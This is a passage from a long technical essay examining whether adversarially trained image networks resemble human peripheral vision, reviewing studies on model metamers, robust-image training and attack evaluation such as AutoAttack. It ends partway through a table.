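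Standard images were far from the photographs on DISTS at both resolutions. Robust images and texforms had similar DISTS scores, but robust images had a slightly higher mean squared error. Harrington and Deza conclude that the robust network represents peripheral processing better than the texform model does, because it discards more low-level detail without making the image look less like the photograph.

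The agreement in DISTS at full resolution is weak evidence because Harrington and Deza chose the texform settings to produce it. The agreement after blurring, which they did not tune, is stronger evidence. These results don't show that the robust network is the *better* model, however. Discarding more information improves a model only if people discard that information too, and the observers' curves showed no advantage for robust images. Mean squared error also depends on how much static remains from the seed, which may differ between synthesis procedures.

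A further test used the networks as observers. Harrington and Deza showed pictures from two of the classes to the robust and the ordinary ResNet-50 and recorded how often each gave the correct label:

| Network | Photographs | Standard images | Robust images | Texforms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 85% | 0% | 85.5% | 59% |
| Ordinarily trained | 97% | 97% | 71% | 36.5% |

Each network did as well on its own inversions as on photographs, as expected, because the loop had matched that network's features. The last column is the informative one, because neither network was used to make the texforms. On texforms, the robust network kept about 69% of its accuracy on photographs, and the ordinary network kept about 38%.

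This supports some connection between robust training and the texform statistics. But the test included no blurred or noisy pictures, so it can't show whether the robust network performs well on texforms in particular or on damaged pictures in general.

### The argument from curves to mechanism

Put together with Wallis's reading, the argument for the peripheral hypothesis has five steps:

1. Texforms capture what human peripheral vision discards.
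2. Robust images become hard to tell from photographs with eccentricity in the same way as texforms do.
3. Therefore adversarially trained networks discard the same kind of detail as peripheral vision.
4. The loss of that detail explains why robust images look scrambled.
5. Learning to ignore that detail makes a network hard to fool.

The experiment supplies the second step, that robust images behave like texforms. For the third, Harrington and Deza argue "by transitivity" that if texforms capture some aspect of peripheral processing, so do robust images.

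The paper describes texforms only as distortions that "loosely resemble the mechanisms of human peripheral processing". This caution is reasonable because Wallis and colleagues found that a scaling of 0.5 is too coarse for photographs with clear outlines, and the new data may suggest the same. On the observers' screen, 640 pixels correspond to about 17 degrees. If the simulated gaze point was that far from the picture and the scaling was right, people should have stopped being able to tell texforms from photographs at roughly that eccentricity. However, they could do so until about 30 degrees.

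In the appendix, Harrington and Deza anticipate a related objection, that texforms should change with eccentricity because the model behind them does. They reply that they wanted to see how quickly a fixed distortion becomes harder to notice with eccentricity, not to build metamers. If they had remade the texforms to be indistinguishable from the photographs at each eccentricity, accuracy would have stayed at chance, leaving no decline to compare with that of robust images. This is a good defence of the design, but it means that the comparison relies on the shape of a decline, which many distortions might share.

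### Why many distortions would fade in the same way

Almost any local distortion becomes harder to see away from the centre of gaze. At 15 degrees from the centre, the adults in the gap-finding test described earlier needed a gap of 11.4 minutes of arc. One pixel in these pictures covered about 1.6 minutes of arc, so that gap would be about 7 pixels wide. If the trend from 2.5 to 15 degrees stays linear, the gap needed at 30 degrees would be about 14 pixels wide, and the whole picture would be only about 18 gaps wide. Vision at that resolution is too coarse to reveal most small distortions, whether or not they resemble texture.

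The display may have added to the decline. If the screen was flat, a picture 30 degrees from the centre was farther from the eye and viewed at an angle, so it would have covered only a little over 5 degrees.

The curve that Freeman and Simoncelli fitted to their observers' answers makes the difficulty more precise. Suppose a distortion comes from pooling over regions of fixed width $w$. Seen at eccentricity $r$, its scaling is $s=w/r$. Substituting this into their curve gives:

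$$d'(r)=\alpha\left(1-\frac{r^2}{r_0^2}\right)\quad\text{for } r<r_0,\qquad r_0=\frac{w}{s_c}$$

Here $d'$ measures how well people can tell the pictures apart, and $r_0$ is the eccentricity at which they no longer can. The statistics the model pools affect the curve only through $\alpha$ and $r_0$.

Take one set of pictures that match photographs only in average brightness over regions half a degree wide. The critical scaling that Broderick and colleagues measured for brightness, 0.017, puts $r_0$ at about 29 degrees. A second set matches texture statistics over regions 6.6 degrees wide. The critical scaling that Wallis and colleagues measured for scene-like photographs, 0.22, puts $r_0$ at 30 degrees. One set has lost detail at a scale of half a degree and the other has lost the arrangement of nearly the whole picture, yet if $\alpha$ is similar, the two curves almost coincide. (This is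 only an approximation, since both critical scalings come from pictures whose regions grew with eccentricity.)

Choosing texform settings to match the robust images made an overlap still more likely. It gave both image types the same average DISTS difference from the photographs, and so probably similar visibility at the centre of gaze. Visibility could still have declined at different rates away from the centre, because DISTS does not account for eccentricity. If robust images had rearranged whole animals while texforms disturbed only fine texture, the two distortions might have become harder to see at quite different rates. The overlap therefore suggests that the distortions have a similar effective size and strength, but not that they are of the same kind.

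Standard images can't serve as the missing contrast, because they might have faded just as quickly as the others without the tasks revealing it. Accuracy was already at its ceiling, which could explain the flat line for standard images that Harrington and Deza take as a sign that the ordinary network is a poor model of peripheral vision. In a simple two-choice task, a fall in $d'$ from 8 to 4 would halve an observer's sensitivity but lower accuracy only from 100% to 99.8%. In comparisons between two standard images, accuracy was near chance and had no room to fall.

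The tasks' reliance on memory matters less. *Metamers of the ventral stream revisited* objects that Freeman and Simoncelli's task depended heavily on working memory, and uses a purely spatial comparison instead. Harrington and Deza also made people compare pictures over time, for over a second in each task. This may have lowered accuracy overall, but the delay was the same at every eccentricity, so memory alone is unlikely to have produced the decline. Their design does compare synthesised pictures with real scenes, which *Metamers of the ventral stream revisited* also calls for.

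### Whether the network and the periphery lose the same detail

Even a perfect metamer test checks the resemblance in only one direction. If people can't tell a robust image from its photograph, then human vision discards at least the difference between them, but it may discard much more. People with their eyes shut can't tell any two pictures apart, so they would pass the test for every network. To show that the network and peripheral vision discard similar information, an experiment must also start with pictures that look the same in the periphery and check whether the network responds to them similarly.

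The texform test does this roughly, with mixed results. The robust network did better on texforms than the ordinary one, but its accuracy still fell from 85% on the photographs to 59% on the texforms, so it responded to many of them differently.

Berrios and Deza (2022), in *Joint rotational invariance and adversarial training of a dual-stream Transformer*, repeated the comparison with a transformer that processes patches of two sizes. They showed it photographs and texforms of primates and insects, 100 per class, and plotted its responses as points on a two-dimensional map. An ordinary version separated primates from insects in its last stage when shown photographs, but not when shown texforms. A version trained on attacked and rotated pictures separated them almost perfectly for both. They judged the separation by eye from one kind of map. Because the second version's training added both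 attacks and rotations, the rotations may have contributed to the result.

Their other results show the effects of the two kinds of training separately, using Brain-Score, which rates how well a network's responses match recordings from monkeys. Adversarial training alone raised the transformer's score for V2 from 0.274 to 0.343, a larger gain than in the other three cortical areas. Freeman and Simoncelli placed the loss behind their metamers in V2, so this is modest support for the shared-loss step, and it doesn't depend on the fading of pictures. But the transformer still matched V2 less well than the other areas, and its score for behaviour fell from 0.500 to 0.441.

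Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2025), in *MAME*, object that tests with model metamers are indirect, because what they can reveal about human vision depends on how well the model already matches it. Their method starts from a photograph instead of noise. They take directions of change from the texture statistics of a robust ResNet-50 at early, middle and late layers. They then alter the photograph along each direction, adjusting the size of the change after each answer to find how large it must be for a person to notice. People were less sensitive to changes in the early layer's statistics than in the late layer's.

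Kamao and colleagues conclude that the network matches human vision less well in early processing. People often miss changes that the network's early layers respond to. This result depends on the common scale they used to compare changes at different layers, which they based on how much each statistic varies across photographs. Still, it suggests that any information lost by both people and the network is lost only in the later layers.

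The network has no centre of gaze, but this matters less because Harrington and Deza compare it with human vision at only one eccentricity. But human vision loses steadily more information farther from the centre of gaze, so a single network could match at best one ring of the visual field. Based on the observers' results, that ring is at or beyond 30 degrees.

### From shared loss to the scrambled look

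If the network and peripheral vision did discard the same detail, robust images would look scrambled because a person looking straight at them sees detail that the network didn't constrain, including parts in the wrong places. But any loss of position information in the network would explain this, including the loss from averaging in its last layers. The comparison with peripheral vision adds only that human vision loses something similar.

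Harrington and Deza looked for a closer link between the two models by giving one model's output to the other as its target and by starting one synthesis from the other's result. If both models discard the same detail, the second synthesis should change little of importance. The results looked similar, more so for a turtle than for a cat, and Harrington and Deza point out "striking low-frequency structural similarities".

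Blurred photographs also keep low frequencies, so that resemblance fits the coarse-detail account just as well. The comparison used only two animals, and Harrington and Deza say that experiments with observers are needed to make it more precise.

### Learning from looking around

Robust models and peripheral vision discard similar information, but this doesn't directly explain why people resist adversarial examples. People who look straight at an adversarial example still recognise the object correctly, so what their peripheral vision discards at that moment can't be protecting them. Harrington and Deza acknowledge that summary-statistic models fail to explain how people recognise objects at the centre of gaze. If peripheral vision helps, it must do so through what people learned earlier.

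Harrington and Deza offer a conjecture about how this might happen. People learning to recognise an object look around as well as directly at it, so they see it at many eccentricities and can learn that these views belong together. Hermann von Helmholtz proposed in 1867 that central and peripheral views interact. Harrington and Deza suggest that the varied views act as a "natural visual regularizer", which keeps a learner from relying on fragile details. They want an alternative to adversarial training because people learn without anyone attacking their visual input. They also cite Ilyas and colleagues' claim that ordinary training on robust images confers robustness without attacks.

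Geometrically, the training examples for each class of object form a cloud. If the conjecture is right, peripheral views spread each cloud out without moving its centre, and the boundary learned from the wider clouds is harder to cross with a small change. In the formula of Ilyas and colleagues, the robust learner similarly acts as if the features varied more than they do.

The earlier example with furriness and camera grain shows when this would work. There, the ordinary learner relied mostly on grain (mean 0.2, variance 0.01), and a shift of 0.21 was enough to flip the label of the average dog. Looking around could change the training data in several ways:

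- If it adds 1 to the variance of grain, the weight on grain falls from 20 to about 0.2, and an attacker needs a shift of about 0.91.
- If it adds 1 to the variance of furriness instead, the required shift stays at 0.21.
- If half the views simply lack the grain, its mean falls to 0.1 and its variance rises to 0.015. The weight on grain is then still 6.7, and the required shift rises only to 0.24.

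The conjecture holds only if peripheral views vary in the same directions that an attacker would exploit, and by a large amount compared with the attack. Losing fine detail in peripheral vision isn't enough, because a learner that also gets sharp views can still use that detail. Harrington and Deza say that only some kinds of variation would help, and they propose the texture-like kind. But their support for this is the classification test and a cartoon of the clouds, and neither shows that a learner exposed to varied peripheral views becomes harder to attack.

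The conjecture also assumes that biological vision has a robustness that needs explaining. Guo and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Adversarially Trained Neural Representations May Already Be as Robust* by designing attacks against activity in the primate brain. They report that visual neurons were about as susceptible as adversarially trained networks. This doesn't show that monkeys or people would misname the altered pictures, since behaviour depends on many neurons. But if the finding holds, people may be hard to fool partly because of something beyond the neurons they tested. The finding also weakens the case that peripheral vision gives a special advantage, because adversarial training reaches similar robustness without it.

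### Later work and the missing control

Harrington and Deza announced a version of the experiment with brain recordings, using magnetoencephalography to time responses to the pictures and functional magnetic resonance imaging to locate them. It is unclear whether they published it. Similar activity in V2 for robust images and texforms, but not for equally visible blurred photographs, would be much stronger evidence of a shared loss than similar accuracy is.

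Harrington's later papers covered other topics. One of them, *Exploring the Perceptual Straightness of Adversarially Robust and Biologically-Inspired Visual Representations* (2022), examined how straight a path a network's responses follow as a natural scene changes over time. Adversarial training made the paths straighter in both convolutional networks and transformers. Brain-inspired components straightened them in the early stages of a network, but not reliably in the later ones. Robust training seems to bring networks closer to human vision in this way too, but the effect has no particular connection with peripheral vision.

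*COCO-Periph* (Harrington, DuTell and colleagues, 2024) compares networks with people when a model of peripheral vision limits the networks' input. A 2023 workshop paper listed in ML Anthology examines which statistics matter in such models. Such work could help explain what texforms and robust images have in common, but it doesn't retest whether robust images fade like texforms because of their texture.

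The simplest missing control is a set of blurred photographs, with the blur adjusted until people can tell them from the originals as often as they can tell robust images at, say, 10 degrees. The same observers would then judge both at greater eccentricities, along with photographs containing added noise or small warps, matched in the same way. If all of them became harder to tell from the originals at the same rate, which seems quite likely given the curve derived above, we could conclude little from the overlap between robust images and texforms. If only robust images and texforms shared the same rate, the result would support the peripheral hypothesis, because the hypothesis could have failed this test.

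Observers could also compare the altered pictures with each other instead of with the photograph. They would view a robust image, a texform and a blurred version of the same dog in the periphery. If the hypothesis is right, they should confuse the robust image with the texform at smaller eccentricities than they confuse either with the blurred version. The coarse-detail account predicts that they would confuse the robust image with the blurred version at eccentricities at least as small as those at which they confuse it with the texform.

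Once the pictures match in visibility, researchers could run the reverse test without new observers by measuring how much each kind of distortion changes the robust network's response to the photograph. If the network discards the same information as peripheral vision, texforms should change its response less than equally visible blur, noise or warping does.

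## What matching images from other networks and layers show

Harrington and Deza inverted one robust network at one layer and asked whether people could tell the results from photographs. Other researchers have matched photographs at many layers of many networks and asked people to name what they saw. Feather, Durango and colleagues introduced this test in *Metamers of neural networks reveal divergence from human perceptual systems* (2019). They start from noise, use feature inversion to match a photograph at a chosen layer, and show people the result, called a model metamer. A robust image is a model metamer matched at the penultimate layer of an adversarially trained network.

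### Naming a picture and telling it apart

One test is whether people can tell a matching image from the original photograph, and an easier one is whether they can still name the object. People looking straight at a robust image of a dog with a misplaced ear can tell it from the photograph, but they still call it a dog. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, use the easier test because people comparing two pictures can use any visible difference, such as the grain of the background, whereas most networks learn only to name objects. A network might ignore exactly what people ignore when they name things, and still produce pictures that people can tell from photographs.

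If a network responds to a picture as it does to a photograph of a dog, but people can't name the picture, the network must ignore something that people need. A picture that people can name is much weaker evidence that the network and people discard the same information. A network that passed its input on unchanged would discard nothing, but people could still name its metamers because they would be exact copies of the photographs. A recognisable robust image therefore shows only that the network keeps enough for people to name the object.

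### Recognition from early to late layers

In the 2019 study, Feather and colleagues used 36 photographs from each of 16 everyday categories and made metamers from selected layers of VGG-19, Inception-V3 and ResNet-101. Sixteen people each sorted ten pictures per layer of each network. They recognised the pictures from early layers well but could no longer do so by the final layers of all three networks.

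If two pictures produce the same activity at one layer, they also produce the same activity at every later layer, so the set of matching pictures can only stay the same or grow. By the late layers, the set included pictures that people couldn't recognise. The growth would have been harmless if it had added only other pictures of dogs.

One reviewer of the 2019 paper noted, in comments that NeurIPS (2019) published alongside it, that the matches were imperfect. The correlation between the network's responses to a metamer and its photograph was sometimes only 0.9, and deeper layers seemed harder to match. Both studies kept a metamer only if it matched its photograph better than any of a million random pairs of pictures matched each other, and if the network gave both the same label. In the 2023 study, how closely the remaining metamers matched their photographs did not predict which ones people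 recognised.

The 2023 study used 400 photographs, 25 from each of 16 categories. People saw each picture for 300 milliseconds, followed by a burst of noise, and then clicked on one of 16 category icons, so guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. They identified about 89% or more of the original photographs correctly. Feather and colleagues tested ten ordinarily trained networks, five of which had learned from larger collections of pictures. Human recognition of every network's metamers fell towards chance at the latest stages, while the network labelled its own metamers as reliably as the photographs. People's wrong answers had no detectable pattern, so the metamers didn't look like some other object either.

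Networks that learn without labels gave similar results, as did networks trained on pictures with altered textures, which forces them to rely more on shape. The common criticism that networks rely more on texture than shape therefore doesn't explain why people can't recognise the matching images from standard networks.

### The gain from adversarial training

Feather and colleagues then tested five adversarially trained networks, some using the ResNet-50 design and others using AlexNet, an eight-layer design from 2012. Twenty people took part for each design. Participants recognised the metamers of all five networks significantly better than those of the ordinary network.

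For comparison, Feather and colleagues trained the same network designs on pictures with random changes of the same size as the attacks, but this did not bring the same benefit. When AlexNet was trained on random changes with an L2 budget of 1, people recognised its final-stage metamers no better than chance. The final-stage metamers of the adversarially trained AlexNet were about as recognisable as the third-layer metamers of the one trained on random changes.

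Kaur and colleagues got recognisable pictures from a network trained with random noise, which seems to conflict with this result, but their noise was far larger. At $\sigma=0.5$, noise on a picture with 150,000 values has a typical L2 size of about 194, compared with a budget of 3 for the ResNet-50 here. They also averaged the network's scores over many noisy copies, which smooths its gradients. Together, the studies suggest that small random changes don't make a network's metamers recognisable, but that large ones combined with averaging might.

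Adversarial training did not make metamers from late layers fully recognisable in any network. The scores may overstate how recognisable the metamers are, because someone choosing among 16 icons can beat chance even when the picture is badly distorted.

Feather and colleagues also tried to improve the standard AlexNet's metamers without retraining the network. They added to the loop a penalty for large differences between neighbouring pixels, which discourages static. People recognised the resulting images better than those made without the penalty, but not as well as those from the adversarially trained AlexNet. A lack of fine static therefore doesn't fully explain why robust images are more recognisable, which weakens the simplest version of the coarse-detail account.

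Adversarial training also helped with sound. People heard a two-second clip and picked the word in the middle of it from 793 options, and they generally did better with metamers from adversarially trained speech networks. Training against attacks on the cochleagram, a map of the sound's strength at each frequency and moment after filters like those of the inner ear, helped more than training against attacks on the raw sound wave. In one of five cases, training against sound-wave attacks had no significant benefit.

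Hearing has no centre of gaze, so the gain from adversarial training can't depend on anything specific to peripheral vision. Human hearing also seems to use statistics averaged over time, so a more general form of the peripheral hypothesis could still be true. But people couldn't recognise speech in metamers that matched only such averages.

### Equal robustness, different pictures

If robustness itself made metamers recognisable, more robust networks should have more recognisable metamers. Feather and colleagues found this pattern across 26 image networks of all kinds, with a correlation of 0.73. But most of that correlation comes from the difference between networks with adversarial training and those without it. Among 25 adversarially trained networks from a well-known robustness benchmark, the correlation was only 0.31 and not statistically significant. With so few networks, the true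 correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 0.6, so this doesn't rule out a moderate link.

A comparison of two modified versions of AlexNet is more informative, because they were about equally robust. One of them, LowpassAlexNet, reduces aliasing, an error that occurs when a network shrinks its maps by skipping values. For example, a row of black and white stripes might have brightnesses (0, 10, 0, 10). A network that keeps every second value gets (0, 0), the same as for a solid black row, so the stripes could be a metamer of black for that network. If the network first averages neighbouring values, the stripes give (5, 5) and the black row still gives (0, 0), so they no longer match. LowpassAlexNet applies a low-pass filter before it shrinks its maps, which has a similar effect.

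The other network, VOneAlexNet, starts with fixed filters modelled on V1 and adds noise to their responses during training. VOneAlexNet and LowpassAlexNet both withstood attacks better than the standard AlexNet, and Feather and colleagues found no significant difference in robustness between the two. But the twenty people who saw the two networks' metamers recognised LowpassAlexNet's much better. The advantage appeared mainly in metamers from intermediate stages, and those from the final stages improved little.

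Two simple networks show how robustness and recognisability can come apart. Suppose every dog in the training photographs is brown and every frog is green:

- One network looks only at the overall colour. It is robust, because a small change can't turn a brown picture green. But any brown smear can be a metamer of a dog, and people wouldn't recognise it.
- The other network measures shape and camera grain separately, and relies mostly on the grain to choose a label. An attacker can fool it by altering the grain. But a metamer has to match both measurements, so it must have the shape of a dog, and people would recognise it.

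A network is robust if it gives the right label to pictures that people can't tell from the original. This doesn't guarantee recognisability, which means that people give the right label to pictures that the network can't tell from the original. Nor does recognisability guarantee that the network is robust.

The colour-based network would also call the frog a dog if someone painted it brown. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) argued early on that networks fail because they ignore too much. It made metamers by matching the 1,000 class scores of a large ResNet, and described this as an adversarial attack on all the scores at once, with no limit on the size of the change. Such failures are a problem for any account in which throwing away detail always makes a network safer, because the effect depends on which detail the network throws away.

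VOneAlexNet gained its robustness from a model of early vision, but its metamers were much less recognisable than those of the equally robust LowpassAlexNet. Robustness alone can't explain this difference. Neither can a strict version of the peripheral hypothesis, in which one loss of detail produces both the robustness and the look of the images. A looser version could still hold for adversarially trained networks, since neither of these two networks was trained that way.

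The result gives the coarse-detail account only limited support, even though the better network contains low-pass filters. These filters remove some fine detail, but they are there to stop the rest of the network from mistaking it for coarse detail. Also, robust images come from the penultimate layer, so an improvement at intermediate stages has little direct bearing on how they look.

### Pictures that other networks recognise

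Other networks might classify a standard image as a dog even if it looks like noise to people. Ilyas and colleagues attribute adversarial examples to brittle features of the data, which different networks can learn. If the loop matched the network's response to the photograph mainly through such features, other ordinary networks should also classify the result as a dog.

In the 2019 study, other networks' recognition of metamers dropped at roughly the same layers as people's. In the larger study, Feather and colleagues tested each network's metamers on all the other networks and averaged their accuracy. The other networks generally failed to recognise metamers from the late layers of the standard ResNet-50, but did better with those from adversarially trained networks. Across 219 stages of the image networks, other networks largely recognised the same metamers that people did.

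Feather and colleagues conclude that ordinary networks have idiosyncratic invariances, meaning that each network's responses stay the same under some image changes that alter the responses of other networks. Adversarial training seems to remove some of these invariances. If it had added new ones instead, other networks would have recognised the resulting metamers less often.

This fits the cleaner-features account of Allen-Zhu and Li well. If ordinary training leaves a different mixture of unrelated patterns in each network's neurons, a picture that matches one network's response through that mixture won't match another's. The removal of brittle features explains less here, but it must play some part. The network that Ilyas and colleagues trained on noise-seeded standard images did much better than chance on ordinary pictures, so such images must contain some features that other networks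 can learn.

People might have idiosyncratic invariances too. Another reviewer suggested that a metamer made for one person's brain might be unrecognisable to other people. No one can test this yet, because making a metamer requires access to every response it has to match. Feather and colleagues reply that adversarial training and reduced aliasing both make networks less idiosyncratic, so a recognition system need not be so idiosyncratic.

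*Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (Lukas, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) extends this idea by matching several networks at once. The loop takes ten steps towards matching one network, then switches to the next, for 40,000 steps in total. A change that exploits a peculiarity of one network will usually spoil the match with another, so the loop has to find changes that work for all of them.

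Lukas and colleagues compared six sets of networks, matching layers at about 20%, 50% and 80% of each network's depth. At about 80%, matching a single VGG-19 gave unrecognisable pictures, while matching an ensemble of four convolutional networks, none of them adversarially trained, gave recognisable ones. If this result holds up, a network that isn't robust can help produce a recognisable inversion if the other networks rule out its invisible shortcuts.

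Lukas and colleagues measured recognisability with about 25 networks that had not helped to make the pictures, and ran no experiment with people. On average, these networks gave the expected label to 42% of the late-stage pictures. In most of the group's earlier attempts, the figure was below 20%. VGG-19 was not in the four-network ensemble, so the choice of networks might explain some of the difference between the two.

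The robust ensembles gave the clearest pictures. Four adversarially trained transformers produced pictures that looked natural, but other networks recognised them poorly. Adversarially trained convolutional networks left a repeating checkerboard in bright areas such as the sky, which Lukas and colleagues attribute to overlapping convolutions. Some of the odd texture in a robust image may therefore come from the network's architecture rather than from what the network or human vision discards.

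### Whether robust networks agree

If adversarial training removes what is peculiar to each network, robust networks should become more alike. This is hard to check with ordinary photographs, because features such as fur and ears occur together in them. Suppose one network detects fur and another detects ears. Both respond strongly to photographs of dogs, so they seem similar. But if we invert the fur detector starting from a photograph of a fish, we get a furry fish, and the ear detector doesn't respond to it.

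*If you've trained one you've trained them all* (Jones et al., 2022) used such inverted images to compare networks with different architectures. The networks were less similar than standard measures had suggested, but the similarity rose with robustness. According to *a better index of similarity*, a post on Jones's website, making one network more robust even made it more similar to networks that were not robust.

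Jones and colleagues also found that the overlap between robust and ordinary networks is asymmetric. For example, Harrington and Deza's ordinary network could label most of the robust images, but their robust network could label none of the standard images. So the ordinary network seems to respond to much of what the robust one uses, and also to other patterns. The cleaner-features account again predicts this.

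*Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) repeated the comparison with four similarity measures and three sets of photographs. With inverted images, similarity again rose with robustness on all three sets. With ordinary photographs, the networks' internal responses clearly became more alike only on the full ImageNet collection, and their predictions agreed less often as robustness increased. The researchers traced the disagreement to the last layer, which turns features into labels. When they retrained that layer, the predictions became more alike.

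*Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022) also found that adversarial training leads networks with different architectures to ignore more of the same changes to an image. But networks trained by different robust methods had less in common, and how much they shared depended on the architecture. The first result makes Harrington and Deza's reliance on a single robust ResNet-50 less worrying, although another robust network could still give somewhat different images.

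The peripheral hypothesis also requires robust networks to be similar to human vision, which doesn't follow from their similarity to each other. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) compared nine adversarially trained networks with recordings from V4 and the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, two areas involved in recognising objects. It measured how closely a network's evidence for one category over another matches the brain's from picture to picture. The robust networks matched each other closely, but matched the brain slightly less well than ordinary networks did.

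This is compatible with Berrios and Deza's finding that adversarial training improved a transformer's match with V2, because V2 is an earlier area, but it makes the improvement look less like part of a general shift towards primate vision. The 2023 study by Feather and colleagues is another reason for caution, because the recognisability of metamers across its image networks had no significant correlation with Brain-Score results for V1, V2, V4 or the inferior temporal cortex.

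### Recognition without a measure of arrangement

These studies all test what makes a picture recognisable, which is only half of the claim about how the images look. In a naming task, "dog" is the correct answer whether the dog is intact or has its ears in the wrong place. The results are therefore little evidence about whether the scrambling comes from averaged maps, imperfectly aligned gradients or a loss of position information like that in crowding.

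Averaging over positions is unlikely to be the only reason robust images look scrambled. AlexNet's last layers don't average this way, because each unit there has a separate weight for every position in the maps below. Yet people still have some trouble recognising the late metamers of an adversarially trained AlexNet, though they recognise them better than those of a standard one. These metamers may, however, be hard to recognise for some reason other than jumbled parts.

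An example from Klabunde and colleagues suggests another reason why robust images can look disjointed. They inverted a photograph of a fish against a dark background, starting from a different photograph. The results from two robust networks contained the fish's fins and texture but not the background. The networks relied mainly on the fins and texture, so reproducing the rest would have done little to improve the match. An image made this way can contain convincing parts of an object, even in the right places, without the surroundings that would hold them together.

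The missing test of the effect of averaging would compare images matched to a robust ResNet-50's features just before and just after its averaging step. This test needs a different task from naming the animal. People could instead click on its eyes, ears and paws, and the distance between those clicks and the same parts in the original photograph would measure scrambling directly.

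## Whether training on robust images makes a network robust

Harrington and Deza support their conjecture about learning from looking around with an earlier finding that a network becomes robust simply by training on robust images.

Ilyas and colleagues reported it for CIFAR-10. They replaced every training photograph with its robust image, kept the label and trained a new ResNet-50 on the result in the ordinary way. They then attacked it on ordinary test photographs and counted how many it still classified correctly:

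| Training | No attack | L2 budget 0.25 | L2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on photographs | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0% |
| Adversarial, on photographs | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, on robust images with photograph seeds | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, on robust images with noise seeds | 84.10% | 48.27% | 29.40% |

A CIFAR-10 picture holds 3,072 values, so a budget of 0.5 lets an attacker shift each by about 2.3 brightness steps. Training on standard images gave a new network almost no protection. Against attacks with a budget of 0.25, it classified 0.82% of pictures correctly if the seeds were photographs and 1.50% if they were noise. Networks of other designs also gained robustness from the robust images, so the images weren't just a code for the weights of the network that produced them.

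Harrington and Deza describe this as "similar generalization and adversarial robustness" to adversarial training. That is fair for generalization, since 84% or 85% on unaltered photographs is not far below 91%, but it overstates the robustness. At the larger budget, the networks trained on robust images got only 31% to 41% as many photographs right as the adversarially trained one. Ilyas and colleagues had claimed less, calling the robustness nontrivial.

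They also examined the shortfall. With a budget of 0.25, the new network correctly classified 77.33% of the robust images it had trained on, 62.49% of robust images made from test photographs, and 48.27% of the test photographs themselves. They attributed the first drop, of about 15 points, to a generalisation gap, meaning that the network did worse on images it hadn't seen, and the second, of about 14 points, to the difference between robust images and photographs. A larger set of robust images might narrow the first gap. They didn't identify which property of photographs causes the second. Even on its own training images, the new network did worse than the adversarially trained network did on photographs it had never seen.

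### A stricter attack

Ilyas and colleagues checked whether stronger attacks would lower these figures. They ran projected gradient descent for up to 2,500 steps, tried different step sizes and a second loss function, and never lowered the accuracy by more than 2 points. But all these attacks follow the gradient, so they can fail against a network that isn't robust if its gradients are useless.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, explain how this happens with the usual loss, cross-entropy. A network computes a score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities. With two classes, if the right class leads by $m$, the gradient of the loss is proportional to the probability of the wrong class:

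$$p_{\text{wrong}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}$$

A lead of 2 gives a probability of about 0.12. If we multiply all the scores by 10, every label stays the same and the network is just as easy to fool, but the lead is now 20 and the probability is about two in a billion. If we multiply by 100 instead, the probability is too small to represent in 32-bit arithmetic, so the computer rounds it to zero and the attacker has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein found this problem in a published defence. Almost every entry of its gradient was zero, and dividing its scores by a constant made the same attack far more effective.

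They proposed AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that needs no tuning by the user:

- Two are versions of projected gradient descent that choose their own step size. They begin with large steps, halve them when progress stalls, and resume from the best picture found so far. One uses cross-entropy and the other uses a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the scores.
- The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the label.
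- The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It tries random changes to square patches and keeps those that help, with up to 5,000 tries per picture.

In its basic form, the scale-free loss is

$$-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

where $z_y$ is the score of the right class and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. Scores of 8, 6 and 2, with the right class first, give −1/3, and so do scores of 80, 60 and 20. (AutoAttack uses a variant that aims at one wrong class at a time.)

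AutoAttack runs four attacks on each image, and a network gets credit for the image only if all four fail. Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers and got lower accuracy than the papers had reported in all but two cases. For 13 classifiers the difference was more than 10 points. They recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test, so passing it doesn't prove that a network is robust.

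### How much robustness survives

Tsilivis, Su and Kempe (2022), in *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?*, applied AutoAttack to networks trained on robust images. They made the images with an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and used an L-infinity budget of 8/255, or eight brightness steps per value. They compared the results with adversarial training of the same four designs:

| Network | Robust images, gradient attack | Robust images, AutoAttack | Adversarial training, gradient attack | Adversarial training, AutoAttack |
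|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 52.91% | 0.00% | 31.49% | 26.18% |
| AlexNet | 25.64% | 0.02% | 24.41% | 18.95% |
| VGG-11 | 34.64% | 0.40% | 24.88% | 24.09% |
| ResNet-20 | 7.35% | 0.00% | 39.17% | 35.35% |

The first row looks suspicious even without the AutoAttack results, because learning from robust images seems to protect the small network better than adversarial training does. Practically all of that protection disappeared under AutoAttack, while the adversarially trained networks lost at most about 5 points.

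Tsilivis and colleagues traced the failure to overconfidence. As training on robust images went on, the small network's loss and gradients shrank towards zero on the test photographs it classified correctly and grew on those it got wrong. During adversarial training, by contrast, the loss fell on both. The same problem arose with their own method, which adjusts the training pictures directly until a simpler kind of classifier fitted to them withstands attack. A small network trained on those pictures got 67% right under a gradient attack and none under AutoAttack.

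Their result refutes the original finding less strongly than the zeros suggest. An attacker who shifts every value of a CIFAR-10 picture by eight steps makes a change with an L2 size of about 1.74, more than three times the largest budget in the original table. Tsilivis and colleagues say that the networks fail once the perturbation is large enough, although they also report similar findings under L2 attacks for the images that Ilyas and colleagues released. Their networks also classified only 52% to 66% of unaltered photographs correctly, compared with about 85% in the original experiment.

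Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, suggest one reason for this. According to them, Tsilivis and colleagues trained without data augmentation, the standard practice of randomly flipping and cropping training pictures. They tested how much it matters, using AutoAttack throughout:

| Augmentation | No attack | L2 budget 0.5 | L-infinity budget 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
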